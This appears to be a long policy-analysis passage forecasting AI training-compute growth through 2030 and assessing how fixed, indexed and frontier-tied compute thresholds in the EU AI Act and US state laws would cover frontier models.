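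The sources of compute growth overlap somewhat, because making chips faster can use factory capacity that could otherwise make more chips. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected Nvidia's 2027 flagship chip to be six times as fast as the H100, with a factor of 2.4 coming from a larger area of silicon.

### How long a run can last

A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait and start with better algorithms and chips. If *a* is the yearly gain from algorithms and *h* the yearly gain from hardware, the simplest version of this trade-off gives:

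best run length in months = 12 ÷ ln(a × h)

Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware 1.35× a year, which makes the best length for a training run 8.6 months. The result is sensitive to the rate for algorithms, which is the less certain of the two. The best length is 12 months if algorithms improve 2× a year, and under 6 months if they improve 6× a year.

Yafah Edelman, Epoch AI's head of data, argued for a shorter limit in a 2025 Epoch AI podcast. Edelman thought three to six months was reasonable because developers still have to fine-tune a model and turn it into a product after pretraining. On Epoch AI's trend, training runs reached six months in about April 2026 and will reach 8.6 months in May 2027. If Edelman is right, longer runs can no longer add to compute growth.

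Edelman expected training compute to grow 2.5× to 3× a year without it, and suspected that growth had already fallen below 5×. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, objected that companies were building giant clusters to train giant models. Edelman agreed that they could sustain 5× growth for a couple of years by using whole clusters, but didn't expect them to. So far Edelman's forecast has held up better. *Slowdown After 2028* estimated that OpenAI's Abilene site would be able to pretrain a model with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026. The site is now about as large as that estimate assumed, but the known details of GPT-6 Astra suggest a much smaller run.

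### How much of the world's compute the laboratories use

A developer can also enlarge its biggest run by giving it more of the chips it already has. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Together, those chips could have supplied Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours in six days, or about 15 times that amount in 90 days. No company is likely to devote all its chips to one run, but the largest run could still jump well above its recent level without any new chips or data centers.

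The leading laboratories have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. In an Epoch AI example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows 4× a year while the world total grows 3×. Their share rises by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% after five, at the end of 2030.

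The date comes sooner if other developers grow as fast. Adding Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI brings the combined share to a little under half. If all five grew 4× a year from 45%, they would hold 80% by the end of 2027. Epoch AI has too little information on Google DeepMind and Meta to tell whether they are growing that fast, so 2027 is the early end of the range.

Once the laboratories hold 80% of the world's compute, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world total. Growth in that total is slowing towards 2.5× a year, the rate at which chip sales are growing.

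### Chips, buildings and electricity

Packaging, which joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory limited the output of AI chips in 2025, while the supply of processors did not, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Dean had predicted this in April 2025. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, so manufacturers could expand AI output by taking capacity from other products.

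That room is limited. Dean estimated that AI chips could need up to 40% of those lines by 2027, and that the number of chips made would then grow about 1.25× a year instead of 1.65×. With chips improving 1.35× a year, the total computing power produced would grow 1.7× a year. Output has grown faster than Dean expected, so production may reach the limit early, but there is little sign of it yet. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of the Google TPU chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

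Long construction times could also slow growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and seeing its returns. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a very large data centre takes two to three years, and building a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. Investors who want to see returns before committing more money must therefore wait longer at each step. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for longer lead times moved the date to about 2035.

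The first year of evidence goes against this argument. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2× a year, but the company plans to spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times its 2025 figure. Epoch AI also expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but by June 2026 its schedule of planned sites had Hyperion becoming the largest by computing capacity in January 2028, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents.

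Even so, the largest site would grow more slowly under the same schedule. No listed project overtakes Colossus 2's current size until October 2027, when Google's Goodnight campus should reach 2 million H100-equivalents. From Colossus 2 now to Hyperion in January 2028, the capacity of the largest site would grow about 2.2× a year, compared with 3.3× since August 2024. Growth could be faster than this because schedules tend to leave out unannounced expansions, and Colossus 2 is already a third larger than its July entry. Delays could also make it slower. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

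Power capacity has grown more slowly than computing capacity. Epoch AI finds that the record power capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3× a year. Record computing capacity grew 3.3× a year, so about 1.4× a year came from getting more computing out of each watt. Dean forecasts that AI will use about 60 gigawatts worldwide by the end of 2027, including 50 in the United States, or about 3.5% of US generating capacity. The national supply can probably meet that demand. Connecting several gigawatts at one site is harder, although developers can split a training run between sites.

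### Money

Companies have so far increased spending faster than most forecasters expected. The market research firm TrendForce puts capital spending by nine large cloud companies at $957 billion in 2026, up 106%, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, as reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. If spending grew 60% and performance per dollar rose 49%, companies would buy 2.4 times as much new computing power in 2027 as in 2026, which almost exactly matches the current trend.

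Wall Street analysts expect growth in hyperscalers' capital spending to slow sharply after 2027. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* rises from $777 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If spending stayed flat, the computing power bought each year would grow only as fast as performance per dollar, about 1.5× a year.

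This consensus is weak evidence of when growth will slow. Analysts raised their forecast for 2026 AI spending from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow*. Forecasts several years out also tend to show flat spending because companies give guidance only for the next year or so.

Cash flow gives a more specific reason to expect growth to slow. Spending by the largest cloud companies has grown about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%, so Epoch AI projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Companies prepared by raising money elsewhere. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* describes Alphabet raising $85 billion by selling shares and Amazon selling bonds. In that third quarter, Amazon, Google, Microsoft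 and Meta spent over $210 billion by Fitzgerald's count, 84% more than a year earlier, so the limit on internal funds did not slow them when projected. But it does make further growth depend on lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds faster than a company's cash flow changes.

The laboratories' revenue has kept up with their spending. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $105 billion a year by August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute, and Anthropic is spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, which together equal about 85% of that revenue. The ratio is rough, partly because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

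The size of the economy is a firmer limit. AI capital spending of $1 trillion a year is almost 1% of world output. If the leading laboratories could no longer take a larger share of all AI compute but still wanted 4× more compute every year, capital spending would have to grow 2.7× a year, even with performance per dollar rising 49% a year. It would go from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of current world output. Epoch AI concludes that this growth would be possible only if AI began to speed up the whole economy.

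### The case for continuation

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) examined whether training compute could keep growing about 4× a year, given limits from electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and latency (the delay as chips exchange information). It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030.

A year later, Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projected what was likely rather than what was feasible. It forecast training runs of about 10^29 FLOP on clusters costing over $100 billion, and responded to the main arguments for a slowdown. It estimated that public human-written text would last until at least 2027, and that developers could generate synthetic data after that. It considered power unlikely to be a bottleneck before 2028, because solar panels with batteries and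 off-grid gas plants can be built quickly. It also argued that if revenue kept growing, it would justify the cost.

The answer on revenue looks stronger now than it did then, but the answer on inference, the computing that runs finished models for users, looks weaker. Epoch AI thought developers were unlikely to slow training in order to serve more users, since better models make serving users more valuable. But OpenAI used most of its compute for research and training in 2024, and in 2025 the split between that work and inference was roughly even. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports estimates that demand for AI output is growing about 10× a year, while the capacity to supply it is growing only 3× to 4×. When customers are waiting, a developer that uses its chips for a giant training run gives up sales it could have made by serving them.

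Continued growth, as the two studies describe it, is also more modest than it sounds. The steady reference curve reaches 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP in July 2030, eight times the 2024 study's feasible run and 16 times the 2025 projection. The kinked curve, which includes a slowdown, reaches 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the same as the 2024 study. Neither study supports 5× annual growth from Grok 4 until 2030.

Moving data between chips is a separate technical obstacle, because chips spend more time waiting for data from one another when a training run uses more of them. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated in November 2024 that this would start to limit runs above 2 × 10^28 FLOP, with a "latency wall" at 2 × 10^31. Processing many more examples before each update to the model might get around both limits. The steady curve passes the first limit in October 2027. If the record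 was still 5 × 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 and then grew 5× a year, it would reach that limit in March 2029, so runs will probably reach it more than a year later than the steady curve implies.

### What could speed growth up

The main argument for acceleration is that better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes AI better still. You and Bye put the combined revenue growth of OpenAI and Anthropic at 3.1× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and an annualised 7.5× in the first part of 2026. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate rose by about a third each year, compared with 10% in the accelerating reference curve.

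Vanguard's figures imply that capital spending by the large cloud companies grew 56% in 2024, 73% in 2025 and 87% in 2026. But the extra money has gone into an industry that can't expand at will, and growth in new computing power has stayed near 2.5× a year.

Revenue growth may also have peaked. The two laboratories' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again. You and Bye suggest that coding agents could have caused a one-time surge, as ChatGPT did in 2023, but they don't claim to know how many more surges will come. In their illustration, AI revenue that tripled every year would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years. An accelerating curve based on revenue alone must therefore bend by the early 2030s, unless the economy starts growing much faster.

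AI could also speed up chip design. Dean expected this to raise the average chip's performance for its size only slightly by 2027, from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's, because companies would direct most of their automated research elsewhere.

The effect on AI research could be much larger. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers whether AI that improves its own algorithms could accelerate progress without more hardware. The usual objection is that research needs large experiments, so progress would stall without more chips. According to the note, which Forethought labels as rough, there is a good chance that this objection is wrong.

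Faster research wouldn't necessarily make training runs larger, though. If algorithms improved 10× a year instead of 3×, the formula for the best run length would give 4.6 months instead of 8.6, so the same cluster would perform about half as many operations in each run. Growth in FLOP per run could therefore slow while AI progress sped up.

### Checking a 2025 forecast against 2026

Dean's forecast is a good test of reasoning from causes because it dates from April 2025 and gives yearly figures. It accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Dean built the forecast from estimates of packaging, memory and chip improvements, and used OpenAI as the leading company.

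| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | About 53 million sold, if sales grew 2.5× in 2026 |
| AI data centre spending, 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year |
| Leading company's compute | Grows 3.4× a year | OpenAI's grew about 4.5× in 2025 |
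| Leading company's revenue, end of 2026 | $50 billion a year | Anthropic reached $65 billion in July |
| Chips added by xAI in 2025 | 1.3 million | xAI had about 0.6 million in total at the end of 2025 |

*AI 2027* underestimated total chip supply, even though many readers regarded it as an extreme scenario. Its forecast for 2025 was close partly by luck, because its starting point was too high, which offset a growth rate that was too low. Dean's estimate for the end of 2024 was 8.5 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's figures imply closer to 7 million.

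The larger error was about AI spending, which Dean expected to reach $1 trillion in 2027 but which is on track to get there about a year earlier. The forecast did better on physical causes, correctly identifying packaging and memory as the bottleneck. It also predicted that the leading company would use about 10 gigawatts by December 2027, in line with OpenAI's internal forecast of a low double-digit figure that year.

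Dean was less accurate on how companies would use their chips. The forecast has the leading company moving compute from serving customers to automated research by 2027, but OpenAI shifted towards inference in 2025. The forecast also has only about 20% of compute going to training runs by 2027, which fits this year's small runs better than the expectation that each new cluster would produce a proportionally larger model.

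### From causes to curves

Each cause of a change in compute growth implies its own curve shape and date. The growth rates below don't all measure the same quantity, because some causes limit the size of the largest training run and others limit the world's supply of chips.

| Cause | Curve | When it bends | Growth a year afterwards | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs stop getting longer | Kinked | April 2026 to May 2027 | 2.5× to 3.6× for the largest run | On schedule, perhaps early |
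| Laboratories hold most of the world's compute | Kinked | End of 2027 to end of 2030 | 2.5× to 3× for laboratories' compute | On schedule |
| Chip factories run short of capacity | Kinked | After 2027 | 1.7× for chip output | Not yet due |
| Cloud companies stop raising spending | Kinked | 2028 | 1.5× for new computing power | Earlier versions failed |
| Projects take longer as they grow | Gradual slowing | From 2025 | About 2.3× for a laboratory's compute | Failing so far |
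| Demand for AI disappoints | Logistic | Any time | Falls towards zero | No sign of it |
| Revenue pays for ever more compute | Accelerating | Already under way | Rises until supply limits it | Visible in revenue, not in chips |

The rate for lengthening projects combines the 49% gain in performance per dollar with the 1.5× annual growth in spending implied by Epoch AI's delayed path to a trillion-dollar cluster.

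Predictions that compute growth would slow because money would run out have the worst record. Lohn and Musser's 2022 calculation ruled out only a continuation of the much faster growth of the 2010s, and more recent warnings about cautious investors and limited cash flow came just before spending doubled. The predictions that are on track concern one-time gains that simple arithmetic shows must end, such as longer training runs and a rising share of the world's chips. It is uncertain exactly when each will end, but neither can continue far into the 2030s.

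Little evidence supports a fixed ceiling on compute. Supplies of chips, electricity and capital all keep growing after they become scarce, so a shortage slows growth without stopping it. Only a collapse in demand would level the curve off within a few years. The latency wall, the only fixed technical limit that has been quantified, is 200 times higher than the ceiling of the logistic reference curve. Most of the evidence tied to specific dates therefore favours a kinked curve, probably with more than one kink.

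Growth after the first kink will probably be faster than the reference curve's 2.5× a year, because compute could still grow by up to 3.6× a year even if training runs stopped getting longer. Growth would fall to about 2.5× only when laboratories also could no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. For example, if the record was 5 × 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 and grows 3.6× in 2027 and 2.5× a year after that, it would reach 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP by December 2030, about a tenth of the kinked reference curve's value. One developer could close most of that gap by giving a single run most of its chips for three months, but the timing of that decision can't be predicted from the supply trends.

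## How many models a compute threshold catches, and for how long

If the largest training run reaches only 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2030, it will be 280 times the threshold in several American state laws and 2,800 times the European one. Both thresholds date from 2023, when only a few models had passed the lower one and none had passed the higher. The number of models they cover by 2030 depends partly on how fast the largest run grows, but more on how many developers train models not far below that size.

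### Thresholds in law and who can change them

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Enforceable since August 2026 | European Commission |
| California | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| New York | 10^26 | In force from January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
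| Illinois | 10^26 | In force from January 2027 | Legislature |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10^26 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | n/a |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 | n/a |

Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the EU presumes a model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the developer can contest this by showing from the model's capabilities that it does not. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* gives the text of the law requiring the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Developers must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of passing the threshold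 or learning that a model will pass it. The office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law. *Article 51* currently requires it to amend the number when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after algorithmic improvements or gains in hardware efficiency. It would do so by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months.

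The Commission has not used this power. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, and that the Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the threshold, which is in Article 51. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists no changes to Articles 51 to 55.

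The three state laws define a frontier model the same way, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares their other provisions. The laws place the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which have trained such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York adopted this approach in March 2026, when Governor Hochul signed an amended law that closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

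At the federal level, the 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the AI Diffusion Framework would have controlled exports of the largest closed models. President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models sets no numerical threshold and, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, leaves the choice to the director of the National Security Agency.

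### Counting down from total compute

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning published *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, one of the first forecasts of how many models such thresholds would cover. They first project the total compute that AI will use worldwide each year until 2028, then estimate how much of it will go to training rather than to running finished models. Finally, they use Epoch AI's records of notable models from 2017 to 2023 to estimate how the training compute will be divided among models of different sizes, and count the models above each threshold.

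As an invented example of how the last step produces a count, suppose that AI uses 5 × 10^28 FLOP in a year and that a fifth of this, 10^28 FLOP, goes to training.

| Size of model (FLOP) | Share of training compute | Typical model (FLOP) | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 to 10^28 | 50% | 3 × 10^27 | about 2 |
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 30% | 3 × 10^26 | 10 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 15% | 3 × 10^25 | 50 |

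That year would add about 12 models above 10^26 FLOP and 62 above 10^25. Four-fifths of those 62 models would use only 15% of the compute. The count at a low threshold therefore depends heavily on how developers divide a small part of their compute, the part for which historical data are thinnest.

Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP it is 81 models, with an interval of 45 to 148. They expect each year to add more models than the one before.

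The projection of total compute mixes two growth rates, 6.3× and 3.4× a year. Giving more weight to the slower rate lowers the median number of models above 10^26 FLOP to 64, and giving more weight to the faster one raises it to 101. This difference is small, given that four years of growth at 6.3× gives about 12 times as much compute as four years at 3.4×. It is small partly because both projections mix the rates, and partly because extra compute mostly makes the largest models larger, which adds nothing to the count if those models had already passed the threshold.

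### Counting down from the largest run

Epoch AI's May 2025 forecast starts with the largest training run instead. It multiplies projected investment, chip performance per dollar and run length to project the record amount of compute for each year. It then assumes that other models will fall below the record in about the same pattern as from 2010 to 2024, and draws each year's models at random from that pattern. It counts a base model and its later versions as one, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once.

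| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| New notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, within a factor of ten of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| All models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI's median projection is higher than Kumar and Manning's. It is 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2028 and 235 by the start of 2030, which implies about 140 at the start of 2029. Kumar and Manning project 81 for that date, and 140 is close to the top of their interval.

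The conservative scenario also depends on the choice of trend curve for the number of new models a year. It assumes that this number rises by three or four each year. Epoch AI found that a linear trend like this fit the 2010–2024 data slightly better than an exponential, with BIC scores of 59 and 71 (lower is better). That difference is more than slight, since 12 points usually converts to odds of about 400 to 1 in favor of the linear trend. But with data starting in 2000, the linear trend scores 124 and the exponential 112, which gives the same odds in favor of the exponential.

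Epoch AI uses the exponential for its median scenario, partly because the number of AI publications has grown exponentially. The straight line is also suspect because small models are recorded late, which makes growth in the yearly count look too slow.

To test the method, Epoch AI used data up to 2022 to forecast the number of new models in 2024 above each of four high thresholds. The average error was 5 models, and 8.5 when the forecast used data only up to 2019. These errors are modest for a forecast of hundreds of models, but large compared with the number of models above such thresholds at the time.

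### The count so far

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, the newest from mid-2025, and 22 further models might belong on it. Between March 2023, when GPT-4 passed the threshold, and mid-2025, that is an average of 14 to 24 new models a year. Reaching Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028 would take 30 to 40 a year, roughly double that pace. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were about to pass the threshold, which suggests that the pace could increase that much.

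The forecasts for 10^26 FLOP look too high so far. Epoch AI's median forecast was 10 models above the threshold by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. In mid-2026, Crowell & Moring counted a handful. Public evidence suggests about five: Grok-3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, though the compute figures for the last three are guesses. Eight models on Epoch AI's list have no compute estimate, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the true number could be two or three times as high. Even then, it would be closer to the conservative scenario's 10 or so models by the start of 2027 than to the median forecast.

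The conservative scenario may be doing better because it assumes limited competition, with only three models a year (the historical median) trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest run. Many companies could have afforded a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026, but few seem to have done one.

The number of developers matters as much to a regulator as the number of models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from only 12 developers, and many of the laws' requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, apply once per developer. Totals also include models that developers have since withdrawn.

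### Where the choice of curve matters

Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. If each further factor of ten below that contains another 15, a threshold covers about 15 new models a year for every factor of ten between it and the largest run. A compute curve that predicts the largest run can therefore also predict the number of models covered.

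On the steady reference curve, this rule gives 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and 31 by the start of 2027, almost the same as Epoch AI's median. Its later counts are lower than Epoch AI's because it leaves out growth in the number of models. The next table applies the rule to all four reference curves, using each July's record for the whole year.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Logistic | Kinked | Steady | Accelerating |
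|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 190 | 190 | 220 | 250 |
| 10^28 | 37 | 42 | 69 | 101 |
| 10^29 | 0 | 4 | 25 | 53 |

These counts cover the models that would pass each threshold from 2025 to the end of 2030. For 10^26 FLOP, the highest count is a third above the lowest, although the curves' projections of the largest training run in July 2030 differ by a factor of more than 180. The count depends on the logarithm of the record run's compute, so each tenfold rise in the record adds only 15 models a year. For 10^29 FLOP, whether the threshold covers any models depends on the curve.

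The number of developers near the frontier has a much larger effect on the lower threshold. With 3 models per factor of ten instead of 15, the steady curve gives 44 models above 10^26 FLOP. In Epoch AI's own sensitivity test, the count above 10^26 FLOP also depends more on the total number of models and their spread over sizes than on investment in the largest run.

The choice of compute curve therefore matters little for estimating how many models an existing law will cover, but it does matter when lawmakers are choosing a new threshold above the largest training run to date or a formula for updating an existing one.

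### Fixed and indexed thresholds

A fixed threshold gives developers certainty, because they can calculate whether a planned run will pass it, but the record for training compute moves further above it every year. The ratio of the record to the threshold grows tenfold every 1.4 years at 5× annual growth, and every 2.5 years at 2.5×. More than 2.5 years separated the agreement on the European threshold in December 2023 from August 2026, when the AI Office could first enforce it. Fivefold annual growth would have raised the record about 73-fold in that time, but the known record rose only tenfold, from Gemini Ultra to Grok 4.

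The drawback of a fixed threshold is that regulators have to examine a growing number of models. By the rough rule, the European threshold would cover between 60 and 95 new models in 2030, depending on the curve. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff. Illinois partly addresses the growing workload by charging large developers for the state's costs of administering its law, so the budget can grow with the work.

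Lawmakers could raise the threshold by formula to keep up with compute growth. The table compares several designs, all starting at or near 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, when the largest run was five times that. It shows the projected size of the largest run in July 2030 as a multiple of the threshold. A value below 1 means no model reaches the threshold.

| Design | Logistic | Kinked | Steady | Accelerating |
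|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^26 FLOP | 940 | 2,000 | 16,000 | 170,000 |
| Rises 5× a year | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5 | 55 |
| Rises 2.5× a year | 10 | 20 | 160 | 1,800 |
| Cost of the run above $100 million | 130 | 260 | 2,100 | 23,000 |
| Always a tenth of the record | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reset each July to a tenth of the record (just before the 2030 reset) | 12 | 25 | 50 | 125 |

A threshold that rises 5× a year works on the steady curve but fails when growth slows. It would exceed the record for training compute around September 2029 on the logistic curve and around November 2029 on the kinked one. After that, the law would cover no new models, even though it was still in force.

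This design does worse on the evidence from 2026 than under any of the reference curves. If the largest run is still about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that rose 5× a year from 10^26 in July 2025 would have caught up with it by July 2026. The threshold would now be close to 10^27 FLOP, about twice the training compute of Grok 4. A lawmaker who relied on the best-supported growth rate available in 2025 would therefore have set a threshold that no run exceeded after the first year.

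Indexing at 2.5× a year is safer. That threshold would now be 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP, still below Grok 4's training compute, and it would remain below the record on all four curves until well after 2030. When growth is fast, it covers too many models, which takes up regulators' time, but the faster index can fail by covering none.

### Following the frontier

Regulators can set a frontier-connected threshold without forecasting compute growth, because it moves with the largest training run so far. With the threshold at a tenth of that run's compute, Kumar and Manning estimate that it would catch 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around such a steady number.

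The yearly count might not stay stable once compute growth ends. On the logistic curve, the record levels off near 10^29 FLOP, so the threshold settles near 10^28. Developers a few years behind would then pass it one after another, and the count would rise until it included every developer that could afford such a run. That could still be the right result, since there would be no faster-moving frontier to concentrate on.

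A single unusually large run causes a more immediate problem. If OpenAI had given all the chips it owned at the end of 2025 to one run for 90 days, it could have used about 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The threshold would have jumped to a tenth of that, 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the law would have stopped covering Grok 4 and every smaller model because of another company's decision. Tying the threshold to the fifth-largest run, for example, would prevent this.

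Regulators also have to know how much compute the largest training run used, which developers seldom disclose. This matters less than it seems, because hiding a record run makes both the official record and the threshold too low, so the threshold covers more models than intended. Developers have trouble planning runs because the threshold may move before a run ends. Publishing an official number once a year would solve this planning problem, and it would turn the design into a scheduled review.

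With annual review, the threshold stays 10 to 50 times below the record on the steady curve. On the accelerating curve the gap reaches only 125 times by July 2030, compared with 170,000 times for a fixed threshold. This works only if somebody carries out the review and acts on it. California requires yearly advice on its definitions, and the EU must amend its threshold when necessary, but neither law specifies what the threshold should track. After a year of discussion with governments, the Commission has not changed the EU threshold. A review would be harder to postpone if a published formula reset the threshold unless officials objected.

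### Rules based on a developer's spending

New York's law originally applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists this as a main difference from California's revenue test. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million in compute.

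In 2025 those two tests were nearly the same. Grok 4 cost about $490 million for 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so $100 million bought about 10^26. The tests diverge as chips improve. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, $100 million will buy about 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2030. At the lowest and highest growth rates from Epoch AI's price data, 19% and 83% a year, it would buy between 2.4 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP by then. A cost threshold for a single run is therefore an indexed threshold, which rises by a factor of 1.49 a year at the 49% rate. The record run's compute then grows tenfold relative to the threshold every 1.9 years if the record grows 5× a year, and every 4.4 years if it grows 2.5× a year.

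A threshold based on a developer's total spending does not depend on the size of any single run. This has been an advantage in 2026, when the leading laboratories' total compute kept growing but their largest known runs did not. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion this year, 500 times the original New York threshold of $100 million, and no plausible slowdown would take it below that amount. The number of smaller firms the rule includes is less certain, because it depends on chip prices and company growth.

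The $500 million revenue test that New York adopted instead is easier to check, since companies already report revenue to tax authorities and investors. But it exempts a well-funded lab that trains a very large model before it has anything to sell. The lab would still have the lighter duties that all three states place on anyone who trains a model above 10^26 FLOP.

### Whether the threshold should rise at all

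Every threshold that follows the compute record assumes that the largest models of the day are the ones that need attention. Many people concerned with catastrophic misuse reject this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk partly by a fixed amount of harm, the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. A model that could help someone cause that harm in 2025 does not become safer by 2028 just because larger models exist. On this view, a threshold that rises 5× a year will stop covering models that are still dangerous.

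Better algorithms strengthen the objection, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability. A threshold that tracked a fixed level of danger would therefore have to fall. Existing estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.8× to 5.3× a year, according to Epoch AI. The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2025, using 3× a year as a middle value.

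| Algorithmic progress a year | In 2028 | In 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8× | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3× | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 5.3× | 7 × 10^23 FLOP | 2 × 10^22 FLOP |

At 3× a year, a developer in 2028 could match the 2025 model and stay below even the European threshold. Some developers have already done something similar. DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests in January 2025, but Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes o1 and not R1.

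France and Germany have argued that technical progress makes the European threshold too low. But if the threshold is meant to catch dangerous capabilities, the same progress makes it too high. After three years, a threshold that rose 5× a year to match record training compute would be about 3,400 times higher than one that fell 3× a year to match algorithmic progress.

The usual defence of letting the threshold follow the record is that new dangers appear first in the largest models. By the time a smaller developer can reproduce a capability, governments and security teams will know what it can do and have had some time to prepare. How much time depends on how fast algorithms improve. The compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in 3.9 years if algorithmic efficiency grows 1.8× a year, in 2.1 years at 3× and in 1.4 years at 5.3×. The defence is reasonable for cyberattacks, where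 defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a vaccine stockpile or a screening system for DNA orders may not be ready in time.

A lower threshold would also cover many low-risk models. If the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would reach 4 × 10^23 FLOP by July 2030. By the rough rule, it would cover about 100 new models that year on the steady curve, and probably more, because small models are more numerous than the rule assumes. Most would come from companies and universities whose models pose little risk.

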